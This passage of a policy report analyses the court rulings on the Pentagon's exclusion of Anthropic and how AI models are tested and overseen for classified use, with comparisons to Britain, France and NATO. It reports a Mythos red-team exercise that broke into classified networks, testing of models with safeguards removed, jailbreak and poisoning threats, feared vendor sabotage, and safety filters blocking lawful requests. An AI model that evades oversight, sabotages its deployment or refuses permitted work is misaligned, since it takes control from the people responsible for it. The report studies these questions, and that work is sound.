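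The text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the 2010 law uses "adversary", which helps the majority. But Katsas's definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" would also cover a vendor that sells a cheaper version of its software with some features turned off, and it is hard to believe that Congress saw that as a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

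### How both rulings can stand

The two rulings concern different designations. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under the 2018 law, so Lin could not rule on that designation. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing her decision under the 2010 law, but the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the 2010 law's narrower definition.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors build or run for it. It can't use the 2010 law against Anthropic or enforce Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company. Civilian agencies can't carry out Trump's order, but each can decide for its own reasons not to buy Claude.

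The difference between the statutes does not explain why the two courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's speech, and the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because of a contract term. They disagreed partly because Lin also reviewed the social media posts, which contain the most hostile language, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying largely on the same memo.

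The government's arguments are also hard to reconcile. If the D.C. Circuit was right about the reason for the exclusion, Anthropic could have avoided it by accepting the term, but government lawyers had told Lin that the risk would remain whatever the contract allowed. Michael's e-mail of March 4 fits the D.C. Circuit's version better, since he is unlikely to have been close to signing a contract with a company he expected to sabotage its own product. This makes the dispute look more like a hard negotiation than a response to a security threat. It doesn't follow that the Pentagon was punishing speech, because a government can bargain harshly for reasons unrelated to the other side's opinions.

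Either ruling could still change. The government appealed Lin's preliminary order of March 26 to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about the Constitution, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the case.

### What other suppliers risk

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could apply to almost any AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and decide what goes into the next version. OpenAI agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes but claims full discretion over its safety filters. If those filters blocked a lawful military request and OpenAI declined to change them, the Pentagon could call that a denial of the product's function. Google faces less risk because it has agreed to adjust its filters when the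 government asks. The ruling therefore gives developers a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to hand over control of their safeguards.

Henderson similarly argued that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. The Pentagon would probably hesitate to use this power often, because it wants several suppliers and each exclusion removes one. But this practical limit weakens as the number of acceptable suppliers grows.

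The exclusion also affects companies that use Claude. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Before the courts ruled, more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company with concerns about the government's actions. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

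The cost to Anthropic is uncertain. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026, but it made that forecast to persuade a judge to intervene. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The exclusion still in force is narrower than the one in the forecast, so the loss is probably smaller than Anthropic estimated.

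It is also unclear how unusual the case is. Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting, and the details are on record because Anthropic refused and then sued. A supplier that gave in would leave no court file, and outsiders might see only that it had agreed to the standard clause. One lawsuit can't show how often officials threaten exclusion, or how many other developers signed "any lawful use" agreements partly because of such a threat.

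Many people outside Anthropic saw the case as a test of this power. Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported the company, including one from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google and one from former military leaders, while one brief, by Thayer, supported the Pentagon. The number of briefs has no legal weight, and some of the groups that filed them have commercial interests in the outcome. But former service secretaries and retired officers have no obvious reason to want a vendor to control the military.

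### The rehearing petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit, or failing that the same three judges, to reconsider the decision. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that the Pentagon had skipped the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warned that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported.

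Full-court rehearings are rare, but Anthropic's chances may be better than usual. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, identifies three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive, and thinks the court will probably rehear Anthropic's case. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how many similar rulings the full court left alone. The split vote and the conflict with Lin's ruling are better reasons to expect a rehearing.

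The petition was still pending on November 20, and the court appears not to have decided it by early December. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime. If the wait is long, Anthropic could also lose its facility clearance, since DCSA may end a clearance that a company no longer needs.

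## What tests and oversight records show

The two courts in the Anthropic case disagreed about how much testing protects the Pentagon from a bad model. Judge Lin's order describes how the tests work but gives no results. Outsiders can usually find out who tests a model more easily than they can find out the results.

### Who examines a model

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, neither side in the lawsuit disputed that the host and the Pentagon test each new version before it goes into use, and government lawyers relied on Anthropic's description of the tests in one of their briefs. Yet the official record of the decision to exclude Anthropic contains no discussion of the Pentagon's ability to test new versions, and no explanation of why testing would miss the hidden biases and gradual decline that Michael warned about. The officials who assessed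 the risk may not have asked the people who run the tests.

Keeping the developer out of the testing prevents it from grading its own product. But the cloud providers that do some of the testing earn money when agencies use the model, and the Pentagon is a customer that wants to move quickly. Three other government bodies are less involved in the sale, but each asks a different question.

| Examiner | What it tries to find out | When | Who gets the results |
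|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers and the Pentagon | Whether a new version is secure and handles realistic tasks well | Before each new version goes into use | The Pentagon and the host, with some feedback to the developer |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | What the most advanced models can do, and the national security risks | Before and after public release | The government and the developer; CAISI has published some |
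| National Security Agency | Whether a model could be a dangerous hacking tool | Before public release, if the developer agrees to give access | Classified; the developer only "as appropriate" |
| The Pentagon's operational test office | Whether a weapon system works in realistic conditions | During weapon programs | Congress, with an unclassified version |

### CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian agency that also wrote the catalog of security controls. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

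Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see capabilities the safeguards would hide. This could matter for classified use because a government model may refuse fewer requests than the public version. Testing the public version with its refusals intact could therefore understate what the model will do for military users.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments, but they don't show that CAISI has tested a model on a military or intelligence network. NIST did not list the 40 evaluations or mention government models such as Claude Gov. CAISI's work is probably best understood as a check on the commercial model from which a government model is made.

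In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, then wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked that CAISI keep publishing where possible, because outside researchers and companies learn from its work (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

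Both published evaluations that Budd cites are of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Congress has banned DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems and told the intelligence agencies to remove them from theirs. The evaluations are useful to American businesses choosing a model, but the public would learn much more about what the military is using from a similar report on ChatGPT or Grok.

By October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name used in an NSA press release about handling AI incidents.

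### The NSA's classified benchmark

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that gave the NSA the central role in examining new models. It told the agency to help build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order invites the developers of those models to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

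Companies can decline to give access but cannot decline the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objecting that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of access, but Trump rejected it because he didn't want to slow American companies down.

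It is hard to tell how the program works in practice. The White House finished the program's framework in August but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

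The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had shared an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government system, or borrowing a model to test classified networks.

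The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so whether a model falls above or below the NSA's threshold doesn't show how well it would do other intelligence work, such as interpreting satellite images. In August the White House told developers that the program would leave out models with downloadable weights. Reflection's models could therefore reach the Pentagon's classified networks without going through the program, though the Pentagon and the host should still test them.

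The executive order forbids a mandatory licensing system for new models. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the NSA's work to a secret regulatory regime. It doesn't identify the models, the reasons or its sources, so the claim is hard to check. The claim is plausible, though, because a developer that has watched the government exclude Anthropic has good reason to comply with an NSA request even if it isn't mandatory.

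### What tests find that an authorization misses

In June 2026 Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the results of using Anthropic's Mythos model to attack classified networks. He said he had heard from the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

A US official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the official described the work as a red-team exercise on internal networks, in which authorized testers attack a system so that its owners can fix the weaknesses. This account makes the episode less alarming, but it doesn't establish how many networks Mythos got into. Nobody has published the number of systems attacked, the access Mythos started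 with, or how much human help it had.

If Warner was even roughly right, the exercise showed that an approved network can still be insecure. Networks like these need a signed authorization to operate, which means assessors have checked their controls. But a control can be in place and working while the software behind it contains a flaw that nobody has noticed. An attack can find flaws that a review of documents would probably miss, which supports Carroll's proposal for continuous automated attacks on authorized systems.

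An authorization mostly covers a model's surroundings, so testers have to prompt the model and score its answers to find out whether it answers correctly, or what it would do for a user who persuaded it to ignore its safeguards. Lin notes in the order that the danger of a model departing from its makers' intentions grows when it acts with little human supervision. Tests that compare single answers with a reference may therefore miss problems that appear only when a model carries out a long task alone.

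The NSA's red teams had used Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but they soon lost access. In June the administration put export controls on Anthropic, which forced the company to pull back its newest models, and some NSA analysts received notice that they would lose Mythos 5. One person told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use older versions.

The administration later lifted those restrictions. By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see whether it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One, citing The New York Times, also reported that the agency had obtained exceptions that let it work with Anthropic. Those exceptions help explain how part of the Pentagon could use the model while Hegseth's exclusion was in force. The episode also shows that oversight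 can depend on the companies it examines. If only two or three developers make a model good enough to probe a classified network, a dispute with one of them weakens the government's testing.

### The operational test office

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has overseen weapons testing for more than four decades. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop any function that the law did not require.

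GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Its list of programs to oversee fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. That works out to about three programs per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January, even though the list was a third shorter. The ratio is rough because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military officers.

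The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programs than before, or programs in fields they didn't know, and that they thought this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. A pause in a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office lost secure workspace as well, which made it harder to oversee anything involving classified information, including any AI model on a Secret or Top Secret network.

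The office may rarely see such a model anyway. Its main legal duty is to oversee major acquisition programs, and a model bought under a prototype contract worth up to $200 million probably doesn't count as one. The office might examine a model that is part of a weapon system on its oversight list. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of smaller and classified programs. Staff feared that the military services might choose the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, to avoid some tests.

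The fiscal 2026 defense act created an alternative testing route for new software programs, meant to make testing more agile. But it also barred the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams and cyber assessment units that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a certification. DOT&E's cyber assessment program had dropped from ten civilian posts to five but was back to nine by January.

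Of all the bodies that test military technology, this office has the strongest duty to report openly. It still publishes a yearly summary, most recently DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The law also requires it to send Congress an unclassified version with any classified report, as Senator Warren's office reminded the Pentagon in an August letter (2026). But the office missed Congress's deadline for a report on how the reorganization affected testing. The report was due within 60 days of Congress passing its 2026 spending law, and the office had not sent it by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

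### Who may see the findings

Members of Congress and federal judges can see classified information by virtue of their office, but someone has to send it to them. Almost everyone else needs both a clearance and a reason to know.

| Overseer | Clearance | What it can normally see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Not for members; staff need one | Briefings, notices and the reports that laws require | Agencies decide how much detail to volunteer |
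| Pentagon inspector general | Staff need one | Nearly all department records | The defense secretary can stop some reviews on national security grounds, and must tell Congress |
| Federal courts | Not for judges; their staff need one | Whatever the parties file | Someone has to sue |
| CAISI | Staff need one for classified tests | Models that developers provide | Its agreements with developers are voluntary |
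| Outside evaluators | Needed for anything on the network | Commercial models, and others if the developer agrees | They can't observe classified use |
| The developer's safety staff | Needed for anything on the network | What the contract allows | They may not be able to tell uncleared colleagues |

The Anthropic case shows that Congress may receive little information even when the law specifies what to send. Hegseth's letters to the committees omitted the required discussion of less intrusive measures. The government argued in court that the omission was harmless, partly because Congress had not asked for more. Lin answered that nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper briefing. She is right that Congress's silence didn't mean it approved, but it is a poor sign that six committees received an incomplete notice about a leading AI supplier and apparently none followed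 up.

Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued. Courts can force disclosure, which voluntary programs cannot, but someone has to know about the decision and be able to afford a lawsuit. If a model gives analysts bad answers and nobody notices, nobody will sue.

The NSA's director decides whether a developer sees the agency's assessment of its model, so the only company able to retrain a model might not know which result worried the government. The NSA would have an obvious reason to share a serious finding with a company it trusted, but perhaps less reason to share it with one it didn't.

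### Rules that leave out national security systems

Civilian agencies manage their use of AI under a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, and publish yearly inventories of what they use it for. The memorandum does not govern national security systems, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories, so the public has no comparable list for a combatant command.

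Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, which replaced one from the Biden administration, calls for a separate policy to fill the gap. The Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office had 90 days, until early September, to write rules that include reporting requirements. The new rules were to match the civilian rules as closely as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate", which leaves the agencies a lot of discretion.

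The White House also asked for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days. The methods are to be classified as appropriate, and two White House advisers review them before any publication. If an agency keeps using a company that has repeatedly violated the memorandum's policies, it must report the exception to White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress, so nearly all the new reporting stays within the executive branch.

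### What defense acts require

Congress has used the yearly defense authorization act to set requirements of its own. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, contains most of them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes them:

- Section 1533 creates a Pentagon team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security, and for compliance with the department's ethical principles.
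- Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the department's AI, covering threats such as data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data) and jailbreaks (tricking it out of its safeguards).
- Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for the officials who authorize cloud systems.
- Section 6603 tells the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI, including publicly available models in classified environments. The standards must cover accuracy of a practical kind, such as performance and efficacy, and also fairness and lawfulness.

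Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA comes closest to a general test of whether military AI works. The Pentagon had until June 2026 to set up an assessment team, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The team has until 2028 to assess major AI systems and then brief Congress, and it closes by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*. By 2028 the Pentagon will probably have replaced every model it uses now several times over. The team's assessment framework will therefore be worth more than any single assessment, if the team writes it soon and officials apply it to each new version.

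The act also gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, doubts that the Pentagon will carry out the safety provisions enthusiastically. He contrasts them with Hegseth's AI strategy, written a few weeks later, which tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A statute outranks a strategy memorandum, but Congress left the Pentagon to write the framework and set the passing scores.

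By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next act, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models quickly. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

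An incident reporting program might do more than another framework. It would collect failures from actual use, which tests before deployment can't do, and give investigators records to audit. Its value would depend on whether users recognize a wrong answer as a reportable incident.

### Whether closed oversight is enough

The case for keeping oversight inside the government is partly practical. Publishing the weaknesses of a classified network would help attackers, and developers could train a model to do well on a published benchmark without improving it for real work. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the technical skill and staff to attack the leading models and to handle an unexpected crisis in encryption. Kosiba adds that a human will always check that the agency's use of AI complies with surveillance law.

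The encryption scare of 2026 supports this approach. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken any encryption but thought they could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. In early December the NSA publicly urged organizations to upgrade their encryption and issued specific guidance. The private talks gave officials time to prepare this advice before, as far as anyone knows, adversaries learned of the danger.

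But the talks had begun in the summer, and organizations that rely on that encryption went months without knowing they should hurry. The warning also came from the companies, not from a government test. If they had kept quiet, it isn't clear that the NSA would have found out.

Critics don't generally want the government to publish everything. Budd accepts the NSA's role and asks only that civilian findings stay public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs without evidence that others can verify, purely on faith in institutions. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends that the next defense act protect safety, ethics and legal obligations.

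The critics' strongest evidence is Michael's mistaken warning that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation. The Pentagon had people who tested and ran the model and could have corrected him, but the mistake went uncorrected through every internal step, including a recommendation by two senior officials, until Anthropic challenged it in open court. An outside reader with access to the test procedures could probably have caught it in an afternoon.

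In the Mythos exercise, by contrast, a secret internal test found weaknesses that the normal approvals had apparently missed. But the public heard of it only because a senator described it, perhaps inaccurately, and outsiders cannot check whether the networks' owners have fixed the weaknesses.

A sensible compromise would be to publish which models the government has tested, for what kinds of task, who ran the tests and how often the models failed, while keeping the prompts, network details and individual failures secret. The operational test office already reports on weapons in roughly this way, but no rule yet requires the same for AI models on classified networks.

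Without such reports, the lack of any publicly known failure by a model on a classified network means very little. The models may be performing well, analysts may have caught and corrected errors without telling anyone, or nobody may have noticed the errors.

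## How other countries approve AI developers for classified work

Comparing the United States with Britain and France helps show which outcomes follow from American rules and which would probably occur wherever a government buys advanced AI from a few large companies. Britain and France have similar security concerns but their own rules and much smaller AI industries. The comparison relies mostly on written policies and announcements, which are better evidence of what governments require and buy than of how approvals work in practice.

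### Britain

Britain's version of the American facility clearance, the Facility Security Clearance (FSC), has a narrower purpose. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024), a company needs an FSC to keep material classified Secret or above on its own premises, and each site needs a separate one. An AI developer that hands over its model's weights and sends a few vetted engineers to a government building would probably not need one.

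A British company can't request a clearance for itself either. It needs a sponsor, which can be a government department, a cleared supplier with that department's agreement, a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain, or an international organization such as NATO. For Ministry of Defence (MOD) contracts, the ministry's Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) checks the company and approves the site. Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, starts the process once it has chosen a supplier. A supplier must ask permission through a separate procedure before bringing another company into classified work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026) updated that procedure in April.

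British rules are, on paper, easier for newcomers. A company without an FSC may bid for classified work, and officials may not favor cleared companies when shortlisting. If bidders need secret documents at their own premises to prepare a bid, ISAC can grant a provisional clearance. Officials can also brief a bidder's vetted staff on government premises. The winner must get its full clearance before the department awards the contract. This should avoid the sponsorship trap that companies described to MITRE. But a buyer in a hurry could still find reasons to choose a bidder that can start at once, and the policy sets no deadline for ISAC.

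ISAC's test of foreign ownership is nearly the same as the American one, but the remedy is simpler. At least half of the board must be British nationals who live in the UK, and dual nationals usually count. If the board is split evenly, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The MOD can insist on a British majority when a contract concerns critical infrastructure or the company will hold a lot of classified material.

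An American company could therefore own a British subsidiary outright, choose half its directors from abroad and still meet the published minimum, even for Top Secret work. ISAC would also have to be satisfied that the owner could not control the classified work. In the United States, a foreign owner with that much control would usually need a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. Britain could hardly be much stricter and still buy from the leading developers, most of which are American. Even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company.

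Britain already requires a cleared company to name an officer responsible for cybersecurity, which MITRE has only proposed for the United States. ISAC may refuse a clearance without giving a reason. Its staff are supposed to visit Top Secret sites every year and Secret sites every two years, but DCSA's record suggests they may not manage it.

Britain is also more secretive than the United States about which companies have clearances. A company's FSC status is sensitive information that it may share only with government staff and other cleared suppliers. Outsiders therefore can't list the AI developers with British clearances, and the evidence about which developers have them comes from contracts.

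The largest of these contracts went to Google Cloud, an American company, which announced in September 2025 that it would host an air-gapped cloud for the MOD and provide Google's AI tools through it (Google Cloud, 2025). The data stays in the UK under the ministry's direct control. SC Media's *UK MoD strikes £400M cloud deal with Google* put the value at £400 million and reported that the ministry wanted the system partly to share information securely with the United States. The Stack described the contract as covering secret workloads.

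British companies have a different and much smaller route. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a £180 million program that makes the government an early customer of British AI companies. Arondite, a defense technology company, won £3.1 million to extend Cobalt, a platform that the Royal Navy and an army air assault brigade already use. The extension is meant to let the armed forces swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword won £2 million to run open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure. The companies must do all the development work in Britain but keep the intellectual property.

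Arondite's award is worth less than a hundredth of the Google contract, though the two aren't strictly comparable because a cloud contract also pays for computers and storage. Britain is buying the means to switch between models, many of which will be foreign, and is paying neither company to train a rival to the leading ones.

### France

The French military works with Mistral, France's own leading AI developer. In 2025 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces reported that its AI agency, AMIAD, had signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. According to Army Recognition, a three-year framework agreement followed on December 16, 2025, and the ministry announced it the following January. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reported that the armed forces, the ministry's departments and some affiliated bodies can use Mistral's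 models, software and services, and that AMIAD oversees the arrangement. Because the affiliated bodies include the Atomic Energy Commission, the agreement has a wider reach than the Pentagon's prototype contracts with individual developers.

Mistral says its models run on France's own systems and not on foreign or commercial clouds, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. The agreement therefore needs no American host. The ministry also has its own supercomputer, Asgard. Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, lists uses from drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions to running Pendragon, an experimental robotic combat unit. These uses differ greatly in sensitivity, and the framework agreement, as a purchasing contract, doesn't show which of them run on a classified network.

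The security approvals are separate from the purchase. Under France's general instruction on protecting defense secrets, the contracting authority starts a company's clearance, as in Britain and the United States, and the investigation considers foreign control. French ownership makes the investigation easier, but a company can be a useful supplier without it. Mistral is partly foreign-owned, with stakes held by the Dutch company ASML and American venture capital funds.

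Cloud services can also seek the SecNumCloud qualification from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. It covers sensitive data but not defense secrets, so it is closer to FedRAMP than to IL6. Unlike FedRAMP, it restricts ownership. The provider must have its headquarters in the European Union, a single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24%, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. These rules are meant to keep data beyond the reach of foreign law, including American law. Google could not qualify in its own name, but a European company running American software could in principle.

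In June 2026 France named military AI an "essential security interest", the category that lets EU countries depart from the usual public purchasing rules. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) quotes the minister, Catherine Vautrin, as putting AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. She expects some purchases to take weeks instead of months and start-ups to join more quickly. The ministry also wants to control the dependencies it accepts, so it could still knowingly choose foreign technology.

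The decision covers AI inside systems that permit or prevent the use of force, so a chatbot that drafts contracts would probably fall outside it. The decision may also change less than the announcement suggests, because European governments already make most of their defense purchases without open competition. The EU's defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, estimated in June 2026 that about 80% were direct awards, according to IRIS (2026), a French think tank.

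France's preference for its own suppliers extends beyond the military. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported in June that the government had barred civil servants from using tools such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model. But France failed, at least for now, to win European funding for Arcadia, a command system that involves Mistral, Thales and Safran, because the project seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

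### NATO and its American host

NATO, which has no AI industry to protect, bought an air-gapped cloud from Google. Google Cloud (2025) announced the multimillion-dollar contract with the alliance's communications and information agency in November 2025. The system serves the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, which NATO created to draw lessons from Russia's war in Ukraine. A month later, Australia's defense department signed a standing offer for Google's air-gapped cloud (Australian Department of Defence, 2025).

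Breaking Defense (2025) reported Google's promise that the alliance's data would stay under the agency's direct control and "within NATO's sovereign territory", which presumably means the territory of a member country, since NATO has none of its own. RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) quotes an expert who sees little agreement among the allies on what a "sovereign" cloud is, and thinks this delays purchases and makes systems harder to connect.

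The word can refer to at least two kinds of dependence. An air gap deals well with the first, the host's access to the customer's data and its power to switch off the service. It does much less about the second, the customer's need for new software, repairs and better models from the supplier.

The American government can interrupt that supply. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers in India lost access to two Anthropic models overnight when the government ordered the company to suspend them in June 2026. A model already installed on NATO's system would keep working after such an order but would gradually become outdated. France is less exposed because it uses Mistral, though it still depends on chips designed in the United States.

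### Domestic suppliers, their number and their limits

| | Preference for domestic suppliers | Number of suppliers | Whether a supplier may keep limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only a US company can hold a facility clearance | Eight companies in the May 2026 agreements | "Any lawful use" clause required, though OpenAI and Google negotiated some wording |
| Britain | Money for British start-ups, but an American host | Google for one large cloud; Arondite to make models interchangeable | Not established; Google refers to the ministry's ethical principles |
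| France | Strong, with exceptional purchasing rules for military AI | Mistral, with rules under review to admit more | Not established |
| NATO | Not established | Google for one center; three rivals for an air command system | Not established |

All three governments prefer domestic suppliers where they have good ones. The Pentagon can favor American companies without saying much about it, since the leading American developers would probably win an open competition anyway. France needs exceptional purchasing rules to get a similar result, and Britain spends its money on the software that connects models. The differences seem to reflect each country's industry more than its security rules, which are similar on sponsorship and the basic test of foreign control.

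Other militaries also want several AI suppliers. Arondite's contract is meant to solve the problem that Claude's removal exposed. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported that France's arms procurement agency had begun reviewing its contract clauses so that military systems must accept AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. NATO, by contrast, will use only one long-term supplier for its new air command platform. Its communications agency, NCIA, will choose from Anduril, Palantir and the French company Athea, which all received trial contracts, so NATO could still become dependent on the winner.

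Google supplies air-gapped clouds to the MOD, NATO and Australia, which have separate approval systems. This suggests that few companies host classified work more because such clouds are expensive to build than because of any one country's accreditation rules. The evidence is modest, because these buyers may also use other hosts, and allies that want to exchange secrets with the United States have a reason to choose a company the Pentagon already trusts.

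The documents give the least detail about limits on use. In its announcement of the British contract, Google Cloud promises to support delivery in line with the MOD's ethical principles and its AI policy, JSP 936. These limit use to some degree, but the MOD wrote them and can change them, and they do not settle whether Google could refuse a lawful use that it objected to. Mistral's agreement with France raises the same question, and the official statements about it deal with access, oversight and sovereignty.

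European law wouldn't help a developer much in a dispute. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract. Constantin concludes that Anthropic's fight could not happen the same way in Europe, where there would be no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. A European ministry could still drop a developer by letting its contract expire, and the public would probably learn less than it did from Anthropic's lawsuits.

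Bargaining power may matter more than the rules here. If Mistral refused a use, France could not easily replace it with an equally good French developer, so Mistral might be able to insist on limits that the Pentagon would reject. But Mistral also needs the French state as a customer and political supporter. Britain has less bargaining power with Google than the Pentagon does because it is a smaller, foreign customer, so Google has less reason to adjust its safety filters at Britain's request.

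Hegseth's mandatory clause and the exclusion of a domestic developer look like American choices, while several governments require a sponsor, distrust foreign owners and rely on a few large hosts. This division is tentative, since the Pentagon can drop one leading developer only because it has several others to choose from. A French defense minister with only Mistral to choose from might have been more cautious under the same laws.
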